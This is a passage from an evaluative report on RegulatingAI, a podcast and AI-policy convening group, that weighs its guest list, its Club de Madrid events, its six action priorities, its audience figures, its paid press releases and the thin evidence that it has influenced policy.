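| Former heads of government and ministers | 3 |
| UN agencies and other international bodies | 4 |
| Industry | 6 |
| Academia | 5 |
| Civil society, including think tanks | 4 |
| Unclear from the listing | 3 |

All four sectors appear, but people from governments and international bodies account for 20 of the 38 conversations, more than industry, academia and civil society combined. A few classifications are debatable. Roy Austin, for example, counts as an academic because he leads an AI initiative at Howard University's law school, but he previously built Meta's civil rights team. Reclassifying two or three guests like him would not change the overall pattern.

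The civil society group is small and mixed. It includes Peter Goettler of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who discussed whether markets could regulate AI better than governments, and Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, who has worked on lawsuits against chatbot companies. None of the identifiable guests came from a labor union or a community college, two of the groups Puri had said he wanted, although Stefan Löfven led a Swedish metalworkers' union before he became prime minister.

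RegulatingAI said in its Shorty Awards entry that 37% of its guests were women. In these 38 conversations, 10 of the 37 identifiable guests, or 27%, were women. The entry covers an earlier period, so its figure may well have been right at the time.

Puri does have access to legislators. According to notes RegulatingAI published in January 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, spoke to him for 12 minutes about AI rules and the possible role of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in them. At Davos, Puri interviewed Brian Poe, a member of the Philippine House of Representatives, about an AI framework for the Philippines. Other guests included Sarah McBride, a Democratic congresswoman from Delaware, and Brando Benifei, who helped lead the EU AI Act through the European Parliament.

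RegulatingAI's episodes include a wider range of opinion than its press releases. In November 2025, Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, argued in his episode that states must keep the power to regulate AI. RegulatingAI left that argument out of its release on Trump's executive order the following month.

The notes to Wiener's episode also contain errors, so listeners should check the details. On November 27, RegulatingAI wrote about Trump's order as if it had already been issued and described SB 53 as "now in effect". Trump did not sign the order until December, and the law took effect on January 1.

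### Events since the 2024 briefing

After its briefing for congressional aides, RegulatingAI moved toward larger conferences. In August 2025 it was involved in an AI Policy Summit at Ai4. A summary on *RegulatingAI*, The American Bazaar's page of stories about the organization, calls the summit "first-of-its-kind" and says it brought together technology companies, government and academia. The summary reads like advance publicity and doesn't show who came or whether they agreed on anything.

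The next month, RegulatingAI and Club de Madrid held their roundtable in New York during the UN General Assembly. Beforehand, RegulatingAI announced six speakers: the four former leaders already mentioned, the head of the Digital Cooperation Organization, and the secretary general of a council of former General Assembly presidents. Afterward, it named only the four former leaders. The other two may have attended, but the announcement alone isn't enough to confirm it.

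Participants wanted audits and other safeguards against misuse, and they wanted governments to treat AI as a public good. Löfven gave the sharpest warning, saying that nobody fully controls AI at the moment and that it is already helping to concentrate power. RegulatingAI called the event "the start of a global call to action", but the UN General Assembly had created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance on August 26, four weeks before the roundtable, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The two partners promised to support the new forum.

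### The six action priorities

The online session with Club de Madrid on May 12, 2026 came closest to producing a policy program. In a release that June, RegulatingAI listed six priorities:

- a Democratic AI Governance Coalition of governments, international organizations, industry, academia and civil society
- a Global South AI Readiness Initiative, covering digital infrastructure, AI literacy and the public sector's ability to use AI
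- pilot projects in healthcare, elections, public services and education
- a dialogue on military and security uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and cybersecurity
- a minimum global baseline for AI governance
- an AI literacy and public awareness initiative

Most of these are proposals to start something. RegulatingAI gave no lead organization, budget or date for any of them, apart from a roundtable to develop them at AI for Good in Geneva that July. No account of that roundtable has been found. Puri interviewed Rebecca Finlay, the head of Partnership on AI, at an AI for Good summit, possibly the 2026 one, but he recorded it for a different show, The CAIO Podcast. The notes to that episode, *The Future of Responsible AI*, cover how companies put responsible AI into practice and do not mention the six priorities.

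The second release, apparently about the same session, followed ten days later and got the ITU official's name wrong. RegulatingAI had first introduced him as Preetam Maloor, head of the agency's emerging technologies division. In the text EIN Presswire carried, he is "Priyam Mazumdar" in the opening paragraph, with the same job title, and "Priam Maluor" further down. Somebody probably worked from an automatic transcript and didn't check it. The mistake is small, but the official was the keynote speaker and the session's main link to the UN.

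The second release also said the session's conclusions would go "directly to UN leadership", but it did not list the six priorities or specify which conclusions it meant. The session took place 12 days after the UN's portal for written contributions to the Geneva Dialogue closed. The portal was open until April 30, according to *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a report by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

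That deadline may have been flexible, since the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the same process, is dated May 7. RegulatingAI could also have written to UN officials outside the portal. But on June 18, less than three weeks before the Dialogue, the conclusions were still "set to be submitted", and I found no published submission from RegulatingAI or Club de Madrid on the six priorities.

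### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on July 6 and 7, 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries (somewhat fewer than the EU's diplomats reported) and over 1,000 organizations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. With so many organizations there, even confirmed attendance would be weak evidence of RegulatingAI's influence.

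The two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue identified four areas where views were converging, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks; the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation that includes people outside government.

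Several of RegulatingAI's priorities fit these four areas well. Its readiness initiative addresses the gaps between countries, its global baseline was meant to rest on human rights, and its coalition would involve the same kinds of organizations. The military dialogue doesn't match any of them. The chairs' wording on common rules, "inclusive and interoperable approaches", is also more cautious than a minimum baseline, because it would let countries keep different rules as long as the rules work together.

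The overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the chairs had already proposed closely related themes. While the portal was still open, IISD reported that their draft program included capacity building, interoperable approaches, human rights and human oversight. Anyone preparing an event for that summer would have known what the UN wanted to discuss, and the session probably took its subjects from the UN's agenda.

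RegulatingAI's list is also closer to what governments wanted than to what most other participants wanted. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions, IT-Online reported, and governments were the only group that put capacity building first. Most of the other groups put safety first. Two of RegulatingAI's six priorities are mainly about building capacity, and none deals with the safety of AI systems in general. The many former heads of government on the panel may explain this emphasis, which matters because RegulatingAI says it speaks for every sector.

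### Written work and related products

RegulatingAI says it works through "events, research, and multi-stakeholder platforms". The research is hard to find, and the organization's written work seems to consist mainly of press releases, episode notes and a Substack newsletter called Regulating AI. The newsletter came out weekly in December 2024, with posts on the EU AI Act, using location data in emergencies and governments' role in AI policy. In July 2025, its newest post was still the one from December 30.

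Newsletters like that can help a busy reader, but they don't replace a policy paper, which would set out a problem, compare the options and recommend one. Without such a paper, legislators who liked what they heard at an event have little to give the people who draft their bills.

Knowledge Networks owns two newer products. One of them, PolicyOra, collects legislative updates, regulatory filings and expert analysis from different countries in a single feed, according to CIO Influence's *Knowledge Networks Launches PolicyOra.ai, a Dedicated Intelligence Platform*, which reproduces the launch announcement. A company that sells in several countries might find it useful if the information is accurate and current. The announcement mentions an advisory board of global experts but does not name them.

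The ERAI Fellowship dates from February 2026, so it is too new to judge by its choice of fellows or what they go on to do.

### How many people listen

The best audience figures are on Puri's own website, where he reports 9,900 listeners and 26,400 downloads for the first 41 episodes. That is about 640 downloads per episode and, on average, fewer than three per listener. RegulatingAI reported more than 29,000 downloads in its Shorty Awards entry, probably because it counted them later.

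The 100,000 subscribers claimed later are counted differently from downloads. A download is a request for one audio file, so someone who downloads ten episodes counts ten times, and some apps download new episodes that nobody plays. Subscribing takes one click, and a subscriber might never listen. Subscriber totals can also count the same person more than once when they combine platforms such as YouTube, podcast apps and newsletters. The podcast could have 100,000 subscribers but only a few hundred listeners for a typical episode.

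None of these figures gives the current audience. Puri has released about 130 episodes since the 41 he counted, and the audience may have grown a lot. On Castbox, one of the smaller podcast apps, his show had 14 subscribers and 124 plays in early 2026. Most people use other apps, so the Castbox numbers are almost no help in estimating the total audience.

For a specialist show, 640 downloads per episode is respectable. The podcast would be serving its purpose if even 50 of them came from the staff of legislators working on AI, but the published figures don't break down the audience by profession. In its award entry, RegulatingAI also reported a 300% rise in listeners over a year, without giving the starting number, and said that several unnamed universities had asked to use its episodes in courses.

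The 17th annual Shorty Awards named RegulatingAI a Silver Honoree in News & Politics, The American Bazaar reported. Entrants nominate themselves and describe their own results, so the honor shows that the judges liked the entry but doesn't confirm the claims in it.

### Why press releases make its reach look larger

RegulatingAI's two releases about the New York roundtable appeared on the Associated Press (AP) website. AP labeled both "Paid Content from EIN Presswire" and said its news staff was not involved in creating them. EIN Presswire, which distributed the releases, accepts no responsibility for their accuracy.

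RegulatingAI can't buy an editor's decision to cover an event. The editor has to think the event is worth a reporter's time, and the reporter can then call a participant, look for critics or decide there is no story. With a paid release, the organization itself decides that its event is important. Many respectable groups use releases, and a labeled one isn't dishonest, but it is misleading to drop the label and say that AP "featured" the organization.

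A single release can also appear on several unrelated websites. The June 2026 release on the six priorities appeared on a Nigerian culture site and on the website of a country music radio station. The station's site also carried a release in which RegulatingAI (2026) promoted one podcast episode, an interview with Maya Sherman of the Israeli embassy in India. Few of the station's listeners are likely to have been looking for AI policy. Someone searching for RegulatingAI will find dozens of pages like these and could easily conclude that many newsrooms follow its work.

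The American Bazaar comes closer to real coverage, since some of its stories carry a reporter's name. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI governance, copyright, global collaboration*, highlighted points from the podcast that June. But the outlet writes about Puri often and favorably, and summarizing his interviews is not the same as investigating whether his organization has any effect.

### Signs of influence on policy

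No good independent evidence of RegulatingAI's influence has come to light, such as a committee report citing one of its events, a legislator crediting a podcast guest with an idea that ended up in a bill, a UN document listing its submission, or a witness invited to a hearing because of its work. RegulatingAI told the Shorty Awards that policy proposals from the podcast had "gained traction in international AI governance forums", but it did not name a proposal or a forum.

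The podcast is also an unlikely source of several laws that its guests discussed, because those laws came first. Wiener appeared after California had enacted SB 53, and Benifei appeared more than a year after the EU had adopted the AI Act. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, explained a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material that his state had already passed. Teaching the audience about these laws is worthwhile, and a legislator elsewhere might copy one after listening, but no example has turned up. Poe's interview is a more plausible case of influence because the framework he discussed was still being developed.

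The lack of citations doesn't prove that RegulatingAI has had no influence, because convening often leaves little public record. An aide might hear an argument at a briefing and put it in a draft a year later without recalling where it came from. Former prime ministers do much of their persuading in private, and officials who change their minds after a dinner conversation rarely cite it.

It does leave the claim of influence unsupported, and other conveners have documented more. MAP-AI, a coalition led by a university center in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, also spent a year holding meetings around the world. It then sent the UN detailed recommendations based on those meetings and put the full text online, as the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Calls for Inclusive, Rights-Based AI Governance Ahead of UN Global Dialogue* (2026) announced the day before RegulatingAI's May session.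 Anyone can now compare MAP-AI's text with what the chairs wrote after Geneva. RegulatingAI could make the same comparison possible for the next Dialogue, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, with little more than a short, dated document.
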